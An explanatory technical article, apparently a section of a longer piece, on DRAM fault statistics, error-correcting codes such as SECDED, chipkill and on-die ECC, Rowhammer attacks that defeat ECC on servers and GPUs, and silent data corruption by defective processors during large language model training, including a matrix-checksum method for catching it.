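The addresses of the errors show how far each fault extends. A memory chip contains several banks, and each bank is a grid of cells in rows and columns. If all of a chip's errors come from one cell, the fault affects a single bit. If they come from many cells along one row, the fault lies in something the cells in that row share. On Hopper, 78.9 per cent of faults affected one bit, 9.2 per cent a row, 5.9 per cent a column and 4.3 per cent a whole bank or a large part of one. The remaining 1.6 per cent extended over several banks or several chips. So about one fault in five affected more than one bit, and most of these larger faults were permanent.

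### What altitude showed

Cielo stood at Los Alamos, about 2,200 metres above sea level, and Hopper stood close to sea level, so the two machines also allowed a test of the effect of cosmic rays. The neutron flux at Cielo was 5.53 times that of New York City, and at Hopper it was 0.91 times, so chips in Cielo were exposed to about six times as many neutrons as similar chips in Hopper.

Sridharan and colleagues compared the rates of transient faults in chips from three manufacturers, which they called A, B and C. The rate on Cielo was 2.92 times the rate on Hopper for A, 1.71 times for B and 0.88 times for C. Altitude therefore made no visible difference to chips from C.

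If neutrons caused every transient fault, all three ratios would have been about six. If each rate is instead a constant part plus a part proportional to the neutron flux, neutrons caused roughly 38 per cent of A's transient faults in Oakland and 79 per cent at Los Alamos. For B, the shares are 14 and 50 per cent. This estimate comes from a single pair of machines and assumes that only altitude made them differ.

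On Hopper, manufacturer A's chips had no transient faults that affected a whole column or bank, but on Cielo they had 6.05 FIT of transient column faults and 14.65 FIT of transient bank faults. Sridharan and colleagues considered neutrons the most likely cause. A neutron could cause such a fault by upsetting a circuit that serves many cells, so a single particle could affect far more than one bit.

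A later study in Barcelona, *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays* (Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues, 2024), found no effect of cosmic rays on memory errors in two machines about 100 metres above sea level. MareNostrum 3, a production supercomputer, logged 4.5 million corrected and 71 uncorrected errors between October 2014 and November 2016. The Mont-Blanc prototype used memory designed for mobile devices, without error correction. Whenever a Mont-Blanc node was idle, a program filled most of its memory with a known value and checked whether it had changed.

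Boixaderas and colleagues compared both sets of errors with readings from a neutron monitor in Guadalajara, 470 kilometres away. They tested millions of combinations of manufacturer, type of error, part of the machine and length of time, and found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors. Mont-Blanc's errors increased alongside the neutrons from May to November 2015, but over the next three months the neutron count kept rising while the error rate fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

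The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Neutron flux differed sixfold between Cielo and Hopper, but it changed only moderately over Barcelona during the two years. If neutrons caused 14 per cent of transient faults in Barcelona, as roughly estimated for B's chips in Oakland, a 10 per cent rise in flux would increase the total by only 1.4 per cent, which random variation would easily hide. Boixaderas and colleagues call for repeating the analysis at higher altitudes.

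El-Sayed and Schroeder found no link between cosmic-ray intensity and uncorrected errors in logs from Los Alamos. They suggested that particle strikes may mostly cause errors small enough for the code to correct. That is plausible for many chips, but it fits badly with the column and bank faults in Cielo's chips from manufacturer A.

### Faults that SECDED could miss

Cielo's code was stronger than SECDED and could repair any error confined to a single chip. Its logs recorded which bits were wrong, so Sridharan and colleagues could work out how SECDED would have handled the same errors. They looked for faults that put more than two wrong bits into one codeword, because SECDED is not guaranteed to detect such errors.

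| Manufacturer | Such faults, in FIT per chip | On a machine of Cielo's size, one every |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21.7 | 0.8 days |
| B | 1.8 | 9.5 days |
| C | 0.2 | 85 days |

If flips are independent, the reasoning used above for two hits gives (*LT*)³/6*W*² for three hits in one codeword. Cielo had about 2.5 million memory chips. With A's single-bit transient rate on Cielo, 31.85 FIT, and a scrub every 24 hours, the formula predicts fewer than 10⁻²⁷ triple hits a day across the whole machine. The measured rate of faults with three or more wrong bits in a codeword works out to more than one a day.

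The table gives an upper limit on silent errors, because a real SECDED decoder flags some errors of three or more bits. About 30 per cent of the faults that caused these larger errors first produced a two-bit error, which the code would have flagged. But Sridharan and colleagues caution that the order might differ with other programs, which would write different data. The rate for A's chips was also measured at altitude. If much of it came from their transient bank faults, which were absent in Oakland, the same machine would have had a lower rate at sea level. Even with B's chips, a SECDED machine of this size would have had a dangerous fault every week or two.

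### DDR4 servers and the example machine

In 2023, Beigi and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker AMD or at Google, published a large study of faults in DDR4 memory from two manufacturers. Their 2024 corrigendum corrected a mistake in how they had decoded the addresses in the logs. The mistake had made some errors in one column appear to lie in two, so the study had classified some single-bit faults as two-bit faults. After the correction, about 77 per cent of faults hit one bit and 23 per cent hit several. On Hopper's DDR3 chips, 21 per cent of faults hit several bits, so the proportion changed little between generations.

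The corrected rates are listed below by the part of the memory affected. The labels A and B here are separate from those for Cielo and Hopper.

| Part affected | Manufacturer A, FIT per chip | Manufacturer B, FIT per chip |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 54.92 | 73.50 |
| One word | 1.03 | 0.02 |
| One or two columns | 8.87 | 4.95 |
| All or part of one or more rows | 6.00 | 15.44 |
| A bank, or a quarter or more of the chip | 0.56 | 1.22 |
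| Connections (pins and data lines) | 0.70 | 1.31 |
| All faults | 72.08 | 96.44 |

Beigi and colleagues put the rate of faults that would cause uncorrectable errors under SECDED at 17.16 FIT per chip for manufacturer A and 22.94 for manufacturer B. For the 576 chips of the example server, that is 0.087 and 0.116 faults a year. With A's chips, the server would have such a fault about once every eleven and a half years, and a data centre with a thousand of these servers would have one about every four days.

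The measured rate is about 10¹⁵ times the 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ a year calculated for independent flips in the same server and chips. Scrubbing cannot bring it down to the calculated rate, because scrubbing corrects one wrong bit before a second appears, and here a single fault corrupts several bits at once.

The figures of 17.16 and 22.94 are probably somewhat too high, because they count every fault that hits more than one bit as defeating SECDED. Sridharan and colleagues found that many column faults affect only one bit in each row. Such a fault can spoil many codewords, but SECDED repairs each one because only one of its bits is wrong. Excluding column faults lowers the rates to 8.3 and 18.0 FIT. The example server would then have 0.04 or 0.09 multi-bit faults a year, still at least 5 × 10¹⁴ times the prediction.

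Google's older data provide a rough check. Two of its server types used codes that could correct only single-bit errors, and 0.25 and 0.28 per cent of their modules had an uncorrectable error in a year. A module with 18 chips at 17.16 FIT each would have a 0.27 per cent chance of such an error in a year. The close match is partly luck, since Google's modules were two or more generations older and did not all have 18 chips, but the estimate from faults and the direct count of uncorrectable errors agree on the order of magnitude.

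The evidence on ageing is less consistent. Schroeder and colleagues found that correctable errors began to increase after 10 to 18 months of use. Siddiqua, Sridharan and colleagues, in *Lifetime memory reliability data from the field*, followed one production system for five years and saw no sign of ageing, and the mix of single-bit and larger faults hardly changed. Part of the difference may be that the first group counted errors and the second counted faults, because a permanent fault keeps adding errors for as long as the module stays in service. The DDR4 chips from manufacturer A failed at a constant rate, while B's had many early failures and then settled at a lower rate.

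### Why the bits fail together

Memory cells share circuits because a chip would be impractically large if each cell had its own. One driver switches on a whole row of cells or a segment of it, and one amplifier serves all the cells along a bitline. Banks share the wiring that carries data to the edge of the chip. A failure in one of these shared parts can therefore corrupt many bits at once.

The arrangement of a memory module determines how many wrong bits fall in one codeword. In a common server design, 18 chips each supply four bits of a 72-bit codeword, so a failed row in one chip can spoil up to four bits in every codeword that uses it. If the row returns random bits, there are 16 possible patterns of right and wrong among the four. Six have two wrong bits, which SECDED flags, and five have three or four, which it may miscorrect or miss. A row supplies bits to many codewords, so programs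 that read enough of it will almost certainly encounter some with three or four wrong bits. A failing column usually affects only one bit in each codeword.

Chips from the two DDR4 manufacturers fail in different patterns. Faults in two columns at once came to 4.11 FIT in A's chips and 0.2 in B's, while faults in two rows came to 0.11 FIT in A's and 7.6 in B's. These differences are too large to be chance and probably reflect the chips' layout or manufacture. Two servers with the same total fault rate can therefore differ greatly in how often they have errors that SECDED cannot correct.

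### The newest memory

Little field data on DDR5 is public. Chung and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues each published a study in 2025. *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a new code, draws on both studies and reports that most DDR5 errors stay within a small region of the chip and affect at most 16 bits in a single read.

The cells of a DDR5 chip lie in tiles, and each tile that takes part in a read supplies eight bits. Neighbouring tiles share the driver that switches on a segment of a row, so a faulty driver can corrupt the output of both, a total of 16 bits. In other designs the number can range from about 8 to 32. According to Kim and colleagues, transient soft errors now matter less than permanent and intermittent faults, which come from wear and small variations in manufacture.

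DDR5 chips also contain their own error-correcting code, with eight check bits for every 128 bits of data, which repairs single wrong bits before the data leave the chip. Beigi and colleagues link this code to the industry's expectation that smaller cells would bring more single-bit faults, and they found a higher rate of single-bit faults in DDR4 than earlier work had found in DDR3. The code hides many of these faults from the memory controller, so they no longer appear in its log. An operator who moves from DDR4 to DDR5 may see fewer logged errors even if faults in shared circuits are as common as before.

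## Codes that survive a failed chip, and the flips that still defeat them

SECDED can fail when one faulty chip corrupts several bits of a codeword. Chipkill treats everything one chip contributes to a codeword as a single unit, called a symbol, and repairs whole symbols. A faulty chip therefore counts as one error whether one of its bits is wrong or all of them are. Timothy Dell of IBM argued for chipkill in PC servers in a 1997 white paper, and many servers now have it.

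### One chip, one symbol

Most chipkill codes resemble those of Irving Reed and Gustave Solomon. A miniature version with six chips shows how they work. Each chip stores a number from 0 to 6, which takes three bits. Chips 1 to 4 hold data, and the controller sets the numbers in chips 5 and 6 so that two sums come out as multiples of 7:

- The plain sum adds the six numbers.
- The weighted sum multiplies each number by the position of its chip (1 to 6) before adding.

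If the data are 3, 5, 2 and 6, the check numbers 3 and 2 satisfy both conditions. Now chip 4 breaks and returns 1 instead of 6. In binary that is 001 instead of 110, so all three of its bits are wrong.

```
chip       1  2  3  4  5  6     plain sum          weighted sum
stored     3  5  2  6  3  2     21, remainder 0    70, remainder 0
read       3  5  2  1  3  2     16, remainder 2    50, remainder 1
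```

The plain sum shows that some chip's number is too large by 2, on a scale that wraps round from 6 to 0. If the faulty chip is number *i*, the weighted sum must be too large by 2 × *i*. For chip 4 that is 8, which leaves the remainder 1 that the decoder found when divided by 7, and no other chip fits. The decoder therefore subtracts 2 from chip 4's number, going from 1 to 0 and then round to 6, the original value.

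The repair needs two check symbols because there are two unknowns, the size of the error and its location. Kim and colleagues note that, in general, a Reed–Solomon code needs 2*t* check symbols to repair *t* wrong symbols. Real codes replace remainders with a kind of arithmetic in which every pattern of bits is a valid number, and their symbols often have eight bits.

Two bad chips can make the miniature code miscorrect, just as two flips do with Hamming's. If chips 1 and 2 both return a number that is too large by 1, the remainders are 2 and 3, which indicate an error in chip 5. The decoder changes that chip's correct number and leaves three wrong symbols in a codeword that passes both checks. Adding check symbols lets a code repair more errors. Buch simulated a code with three data symbols and four check symbols, each three bits long. It repairs any two symbols, and so up to six wrong bits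 if they all fall within two symbols, but the check bits take up more room than the data.

### What chipkill achieved on Jaguar

Sridharan and Liberty measured the benefit on Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee with 18,688 nodes and about 2.69 million memory chips. Jaguar's error-correcting code took eight bits from each of 18 chips, over two successive transfers, and treated each group of eight as a symbol. Sixteen chips held data and two held check bits, so the storage overhead was 12.5 per cent, the same as for SECDED.

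As on Cielo, the logs could be used to estimate how SECDED would have performed. Sridharan and Liberty counted each fault once, at the first error SECDED could not have corrected, because they assumed operators would then have replaced the module. By this count, chipkill cut the rate of node failures from uncorrected memory errors by a factor of 42 compared with SECDED.

This factor was calculated from one machine's logs rather than measured by comparing two machines, and the logs did not include errors that the code failed to detect. However, Jaguar ran without chipkill in the first half of 2009, and according to Sridharan and Liberty, its operators' experience supported the result.

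The remaining uncorrected errors came from faults in two chips that served the same codeword. A dead chip uses up the code's whole capacity, so the code cannot correct any second error in the same codeword. More than 83 per cent of the nodes with an uncorrected error had already logged corrected errors from an earlier fault. An uncorrected error was 17 times as likely on a node with a single-bit fault as on a node with no faults, and 350 times as likely on a node with a fault across several banks. Sridharan and Liberty advised operators to replace modules with the most extensive faults first.

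Blocking off the damaged memory would have helped much less. If the operating system had avoided faulty areas by blocking off up to 6.25 per cent of a node's memory, uncorrected errors would have fallen by only 8 per cent, because most of them came from faults that covered too much memory to block off.

### The code inside DDR5 chips

On-die ECC, the code inside DDR5 chips that protects every 128 data bits with eight check bits, lets manufacturers sell chips that contain some weak cells. The chip sends the memory controller no signal when it finds or repairs an error, according to Criss, Bains and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults*. Kim and colleagues say manufacturers hide these errors to protect their products' reputation for quality. Manufacturers also keep their codes secret. Patel (2022), in *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips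 That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes*, shows that on-die correction distorts the errors a processor sees in ways that depend on the hidden code. Patel developed a test that deduces a chip's code from the errors it fails to correct, and a technique that then locates the faulty cells.

Miscorrection is a worse problem than concealment. On-die ECC corrects single errors but does not reliably detect double ones, so after two flips its decoder may wrongly flip a third bit. Its eight check bits allow 255 nonzero syndromes, and 128 of them point to a data bit. If two-bit errors were spread evenly over the 255, about half would turn into three-bit errors. Kim and colleagues cite a measured share of about 45 per cent.

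A controller using SECDED then miscorrects about 55 per cent of these three-bit errors as single-bit errors, close to the 56 per cent for Hsiao's code. Multiplying that 55 per cent by the share of two-bit errors that on-die ECC turns into three-bit errors suggests that about a quarter of two-bit errors end as silent corruption. Without on-die ECC, SECDED would have detected every two-bit error within one of its codewords.

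Faulty on-die check bits can also corrupt good data. A DDR5 chip that supplies four bits at a time writes only 64 bits at once, half the data in an on-die codeword, so it has to read the whole codeword first and recalculate the check bits. If the stored check bits are faulty, the chip may "correct" a good bit in the other half and store the result, and such errors can accumulate over repeated writes. Criss and colleagues recommend that chips not store corrections during writes. They also suggest using the chip's own scrubbing only to count errors and leaving repairs to the controller.

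On-die ECC cannot replace the controller's code, because it cannot correct errors caused by a failed chip, a broken row driver that corrupts many bits, or a bad connection to the processor. Kim and colleagues cite a field report on HBM3, a stacked memory used with graphics processors, in which the controller still logged a substantial number of errors even though the chips had on-die ECC.

### Bounded faults

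A code with fewer check bits than chipkill can still repair most faults if the damage stays within a known region of a chip's output. Criss and colleagues, from Intel, Microsoft and the memory maker SK Hynix, proposed that chip makers guarantee this limit. Engineers call a fault bounded if it can corrupt bits in only one such region per read.

A DDR5 chip with four data pins sends 16 bits through each pin in one read, 64 bits in all. In a module with nine chips per group, the proposal confines common faults (those of columns, parts of rows and pins) to the 16 bits from one pin. A fault that affects an entire row, bank or chip can corrupt everything the chip sends, regardless of any agreed layout.

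On-die ECC must also keep its miscorrections within the region, because one outside it would turn a repairable error into an unrepairable one. Designers can do this by choosing which checks cover each bit. In one design that Kim and colleagues describe, the syndromes of all the bits in a region begin with the same few digits. When an odd number of those bits flip, the combined syndrome also begins with those digits, so the decoder can only change a bit in the same region. When an even number flip, the digits cancel and the combined syndrome matches no data bit. This protection fails if the fault also damages the check bits, since errors there can produce any syndrome.

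In 2020 Criss and colleagues described these features as optional for makers. Kim and colleagues now describe the bounded-fault rule as part of DDR5.

Beigi and colleagues compared the codes using the DDR4 faults described above. The table gives the rate, in FIT per chip, of faults that each code could not correct. The DDR5 rows are projections, because the fault data come from DDR4 chips.

| Chips in the group | Code | Manufacturer A | Manufacturer B |
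|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4, 18 | SECDED | 17.16 | 22.94 |
| DDR4, 18 | Bounded-fault | 5.10 | 4.44 |
| DDR4, 18 | Chipkill | 0 | 0 |
| DDR5, 10 | Bounded-fault | 5.71 | 4.97 |
| DDR5, 10 | Chipkill | 0 | 0 |
| DDR5, 9 | Bounded-fault | 5.35 | 4.58 |

Beigi and colleagues report zeros for chipkill because they considered only faults confined to a single chip, and chipkill corrects all of those by design. Jaguar had chipkill and still had uncorrected errors from pairs of faulty chips. If chipkill reduced uncorrectable faults by the same factor of 42 in the example server with 576 chips as it did on Jaguar, the rate would fall from 0.087 a year with SECDED to about 0.002. A data centre with a thousand such servers would then have about two uncorrectable faults a year with chipkill, 26 with a bounded-fault code (one every two weeks) and 87 with SECDED (one every four days).

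### What the protection costs

Chipkill needs more extra memory in DDR5 than in DDR4. A DDR4 module reads from 18 chips at once, 16 for data and two for check bits. DDR5 divides each module into two independent halves, called sub-channels, with eight data chips each. A code that repairs one chip needs two chips' worth of check bits however few data chips it protects, so the overhead doubled from 12.5 to 25 per cent. On-die ECC also makes each chip about 6 per cent larger. Grunzke (2025), in *Solution for Excessive Memory Overheads*, a presentation from Microsoft, puts the total overhead at about 31 per cent.

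An operator can save money by buying modules with nine chips per sub-channel instead of ten. In the example server, which has 512 data chips, this reduces the number of additional chips needed for check bits from 128 to 64. The cheaper modules can repair only half of a chip's output, so they depend on bounded faults.

Chips that supply eight bits at a time give less protection for the money. Four of them hold the data for a sub-channel and a fifth holds check bits, so the overhead is 25 per cent, but this protects against the failure of only half a chip. Full chipkill would need a sixth chip, which would raise the overhead to 50 per cent.

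Some servers use LPDDR5X, a low-power memory designed for phones, with no additional chips for check bits. Grunzke cites NVIDIA's Grace server processor as an example and considers the resulting failure rate unacceptable. Low-power memory and HBM also send each block of data through a single chip, so if that chip fails, the block cannot be rebuilt from the others. HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, leaves the controller only two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data. According to Kim and colleagues, most systems use these bytes only to detect errors, which misses about 0.002 per cent of errors, compared with about 0.4 per cent for SECDED. These systems make the choice Hamming described, giving up repairs to reduce the risk of silent corruption.

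Microsoft designed a code called RAIDDR to reduce these costs. It is named after RAID, which combines disks so that a parity disk can rebuild a failed one. RAID can work with a single parity disk because the system can tell which disk has failed. In memory, both the location and the value of an error are unknown, so RAIDDR uses further check bits to find the location. The basic version can repair one symbol, much like a Reed–Solomon code. The enhanced version also uses extra bits from each chip and can repair a whole failed chip plus one wrong bit elsewhere. It needs nine chips per sub-channel instead of ten.

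Grunzke (2026), in *RAIDDR*, claims a 50 per cent reduction in overhead, which matches the removal of one of the two check chips. Microsoft has begun building the code into its own Azure chips and has released it under an open licence. So far, the evidence for its reliability comes from simulations and benchmarks, not failure counts from working servers. Grunzke argues that stronger codes would help little, because once memory chips cause fewer failures than the memory controller and the connections, those other parts determine how often the memory system fails.

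### Flips that programs can cause

All these codes address faults that occur regardless of what the computer is doing, but read disturbance results from the way programs use memory. To read a row of cells, the chip applies a voltage to the wire that switches on the row. The electric field also pulls a little charge into or out of cells in neighbouring rows. One reading does no harm, and the regular refresh restores the neighbours' charge. But if a program opens a row many thousands of times between refreshes, some bits in the adjacent rows may flip. This is Rowhammer, which Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and others described in 2014. RowPress, a related effect, occurs when a row stays open for a long time.

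A FIT rate is of little use for Rowhammer flips, because the chance of a flip in the next hour depends on which program is running, and a malicious program can raise it at will. The flips are also not independent, since they cluster in the rows next to those being accessed. Daily scrubbing is far too slow to help. DDR4 refreshes every cell about every 64 milliseconds, so about 1.35 million refresh periods pass between scrubs, and each is another chance to flip bits.

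Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleDisturb*, tested 196 DDR4 chips and three HBM2 chips from the three largest manufacturers. A new access pattern flipped bits with 9.6 per cent fewer row openings on average than earlier patterns, and with up to 63 per cent fewer. Later versions of the same chip design were generally more vulnerable, and the average number of openings required fell by 62 per cent between two versions of a Micron chip.

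Wang and colleagues found up to 40 flipped bits in a single 64-bit word. In a module built from chips that supply eight bits each, at least five of the eight data chips must have returned wrong data, while chipkill can repair only one. Between 26 and 55 per cent of the words had three or more flips, depending on the module. They got these worst-case results by heating the chips to 80 °C, switching off refresh and ECC, and opening the neighbouring rows as often as they could in 60 milliseconds. They also showed that an ordinary program could flip bits, though fewer, on a DDR4 computer with refresh and the chip's own Rowhammer protection switched on.

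Since error correction cannot cope with 40 flips, manufacturers rely mainly on preventing them. Many DDR4 chips try to identify heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but they can track only a few rows at a time, and researchers have repeatedly found ways round this defence. The DDR5 standard adds an option called per-row activation counting (PRAC), in which the chip counts how often each row opens. When a count nears a set limit, the chip makes the controller pause and refreshes that row's neighbours.

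Counting works only if the limit is below the number of openings that flips a bit, and this number is hard to determine. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, measured it repeatedly on 160 DDR4 and four HBM2 chips and found that it changes unpredictably over time. In the most extreme row, the highest of 1,000 measurements was 3.5 times the lowest. In another test, the lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements. Measuring every row of one bank that many times would take about 29 days.

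A manufacturer can allow for this by setting the limit lower than the measurements suggest, but this safety margin reduces speed. For a simpler defence that refreshes neighbours at random, Olgun and colleagues estimated a loss of 5.9 per cent with a 10 per cent margin and 45 per cent with a 50 per cent margin. PRAC loses much less, only 2 per cent with a 60 per cent margin in simulations by Wang and colleagues. Olgun and colleagues conclude that a margin of more than 10 per cent, combined with SECDED or chipkill, could prevent these flips, but they do not guarantee it because they tested a limited number of chips.

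### Attacks on memory with ECC

Error correction makes deliberate bit flips harder to exploit, but attacks can still succeed. *TFL* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, reports that researchers have bypassed both ECC and the built-in Rowhammer protection on DDR4 systems. It also reports that the first demonstration on DDR5 succeeded on only one of ten modules, but that later work flipped bits reliably. *PVAC* (2026), which proposes a defence based on counting, cites a 2025 paper, *ECC.fail*, that mounted Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC memory.

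To get past SECDED, an attacker needs several flips in one codeword, in a combination that the decoder miscorrects or misses. Finding such a combination takes trial and error, and *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that these trials cause errors that the hardware detects and logs. A sudden run of corrected errors could therefore come from an attack rather than a failing chip.

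Graphics processors (GPUs) have been through the same sequence in little more than a year. In July 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto reported GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA GPU. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attack let one user tamper with another's data and could reduce the accuracy of an AI model. NVIDIA urged customers to turn on ECC, which had stopped the flips in the researchers' tests.

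A later attack by the same team, *GPUThor* (2026), got past that defence. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that, with ECC off, four types of workstation card suffered between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Nearly all the flips were isolated, but 387 blocks of 16 bytes contained two flips and two blocks contained three.

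The researchers then turned on ECC, a SECDED code, and attacked one memory bank of an RTX A6000 for a day. They recorded 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption. The example server with a terabyte of DDR4 would have a fault that defeats SECDED about once in eleven and a half years. The attacked bank had 12 such events in a day, roughly 50,000 times that rate. The memory types differ, and a one-day test on one card is a small sample, but these limits could not plausibly explain a gap that large.

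An attacker can exploit error detection too. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, so a user who can cause one every two hours can keep the card out of service without corrupting any data. The researchers also used the flips to take full control of the computer containing the card.

NVIDIA updated its guidance in response, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions. The researchers advise operators not to let different customers share a GPU, to restrict programs from untrusted sources and to monitor the ECC error counters. Monitoring works only if the attack also causes errors that the code detects, as in their test, where the code flagged 11 errors for the one it let through.

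## Wrong results from processors that memory codes never see

An error-correcting code checks whether memory returns the value the processor sent, so it cannot help if the processor sent the wrong value. Suppose a program multiplies a price of 12 by a quantity of 5, and a defective multiplier returns 124 instead of 60. The memory controller calculates check bits for 124 and stores a valid codeword. If a particle later flips one of the bits, the decoder restores 124, and chipkill would restore it after larger memory errors too.

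Memory is easy to check because its output should equal its input. A multiplication produces a new number, so there is no earlier copy to compare it with. To check it, the computer can repeat the calculation or test the answer against a mathematical relation that every correct answer satisfies. Most processors do neither for ordinary arithmetic, so if a result is wrong, the program continues with it.

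### Defective processor cores

A core is one of the units on a processor chip that run programs. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) at Google reported that a few cores per several thousand machines seemed to work normally but occasionally returned wrong results. They called these cores "mercurial" and blamed small manufacturing defects. Meta reported in the same year that it had found hundreds of defective processors in hundreds of thousands of machines, roughly one in a thousand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* that one of these processors sometimes calculated the size of a file as zero, which caused a database to lose files.

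Neither company published exact figures, but the 2023 study gave them for Alibaba's cloud service. Over 32 months, engineers ran a chip maker's suite of 633 test programs on more than a million processors in 28 data centres, and 3.61 in every 10,000 processors gave wrong results. Tests before the processors entered service caught 90 per cent of the bad ones. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, and newer designs were no better. About half of the defective processors had only one bad core, and in the rest every core was bad.

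These figures are shares of processors, not errors per hour, so they can't be converted to FIT. They are also too low, because Alibaba found some defective processors that had passed the test suite. One defective processor miscalculated checksums, so the software treated sound data as corrupt, and engineers needed weeks to find the cause.

### ByteDance's defective GPUs

Training a large language model can use thousands of GPUs for months. In each training step, the model predicts the next words in a batch of text. The program then calculates the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce it. The GPUs combine their results at every step, so a wrong number from one GPU can reach all the others.

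ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, presented two studies of such errors at a conference in July 2026. The first, *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. Thirteen had interrupted training jobs, and ten had failed offline tests that ran real training workloads.

Many of the interruptions looked like programming mistakes. In one, a GPU corrupted a table that assigned data to parts of the model. The program crashed a few lines later because the sizes of two blocks of data did not match, and the error message pointed to a line of code that was correct. In another, engineers restarted the same job ten times from the same saved copy of the model. The loss jumped in the first two runs but not in the next two, and then the jumps returned at different steps. A programming mistake would normally have shown up at the same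 point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

Standard tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. Hardware diagnostic tools caught 30 per cent, and GPU-Burn, a common stress test, caught 20 per cent. The best offline method, which searches for inputs likely to provoke errors, caught 37.5 per cent.

These tests do poorly because a defect often causes errors only with particular operations and numbers. Zheng and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on three of the GPUs with inputs in different ranges. With 32-bit numbers, two GPUs were wrong in every range, but the third was wrong only in certain ranges, and by less than 0.001 on average. A defective GPU may also be right most of the time on identical input. When engineers replayed the work that had first raised suspicion, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others only once in 100 million replays.

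Tests found only a quarter of the cases before the GPUs entered service. Another quarter appeared in the first two months, 10 per cent within six months and 40 per cent after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to wear. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that sustained heavy computation slowly changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. The sample is small, with only about nine of the 23 GPUs in the last group. The dates also record when someone first noticed an error, so a GPU that had rarely erred since it was made would also appear as a late case. But error rates typically rose once errors had begun, as wear would cause.

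Zheng and colleagues ruled out memory as the source of the wrong results, because ECC protected it on both the GPUs and the host computers. The number of errors ECC recorded was unrelated to the wrong results, and the faulty GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and status registers looked the same as those of healthy GPUs.

The second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes an exception in which a GPU saved a 32-bit number in its memory and later read it back with one bit changed, while ECC reported no error. Lei and colleagues suspect that the protection failed, but the bit may instead have changed somewhere the code did not cover.

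### How often it happens

Lei and colleagues built a system called AEGIS that checks calculations while a model is training. In 35 million GPU-hours it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. It slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Three incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss. The other 15 would have gone unnoticed without the checks.

The rate follows directly:

```
18 incidents / 35,000,000 GPU-hours    5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour, about 510 FIT
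× 10,000 GPUs                          5.1 × 10⁻³ per hour
1 / (5.1 × 10⁻³)                       194 hours, about 8 days
```

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Because this estimate is based on only 18 incidents, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 300 to 800 FIT, or one incident every 5 to 14 days.

A server with eight such GPUs would have about 0.036 incidents a year. That is about 17 times the rate of uncorrectable errors in the earlier example's terabyte of memory, which would have about 0.002 a year with chipkill. Unlike the GPU incidents, the memory errors would come with a warning.

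Nearly all the known incidents came from damaged hardware, not particle strikes. Every incident that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPU, sometimes within seconds and sometimes days later. One GPU with a memory fault passed every offline test after a restart, but the fault returned a month later.

The 510 FIT rate is a minimum, because it counts only what AEGIS detected. Lei and colleagues looked for errors it missed by repeating whole training tasks and investigating crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the program that AEGIS did not check, and including it raises the rate only to about 540 FIT. But repeating tasks would probably not reveal a GPU that errs once in 100 million attempts, and AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix calculations to save time. If AEGIS detected half of all incidents, the true rate would be about 1,030 FIT, or one incident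 every four days on 10,000 GPUs. If it detected a tenth, there would be one every 19 hours.

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions to silent corruption in 54 days of training on 16,000 GPUs, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's figure is equivalent to about 290 FIT. If those interruptions were the visible sixth of all incidents, as in ByteDance's data, the full rate would be about 1,700 FIT, or one incident every two and a half days on 10,000 GPUs. Meta's hardware and screening may have differed from ByteDance's, so this shows only that a rate three times higher is plausible.

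### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A matrix product has a property that makes it cheap to check. If *C* = *AB*, and **1** is a column of ones, then

*C*·**1** = (*AB*)·**1** = *A*(*B*·**1**)

Multiplying a matrix by a column of ones adds up each of its rows. The left side is therefore the row sums of the finished product. The right side uses only the original matrices, so it reaches the same numbers by a different route. Take *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]:

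```
C = AB      first row    1×5 + 2×7 = 19    1×6 + 2×8 = 22
            second row   3×5 + 4×7 = 43    3×6 + 4×8 = 50

C·1         19 + 22 = 41                   43 + 50 = 93

B·1         5 + 6 = 11                     7 + 8 = 15
A(B·1)      1×11 + 2×15 = 41               3×11 + 4×15 = 93
```

Both sides give 41 and 93. Suppose a faulty multiplier flips one bit of the 43 and makes it 59. The second row of *C* then adds up to 109, but *A*(*B*·**1**) still gives 93, so the second row contains an error of 16. The same check on columns should give 62 and 72, but the first column now adds up to 78. The wrong number is therefore in the second row and first column, and subtracting 16 repairs it. As with chipkill, one check gives the size of the error and a second gives its location.

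The check takes little extra computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the row check needs about 17 million, plus some additions. The check misses two errors in one row that cancel out. It also misses an error already present in *A* or *B*, because the relation holds for any two matrices.

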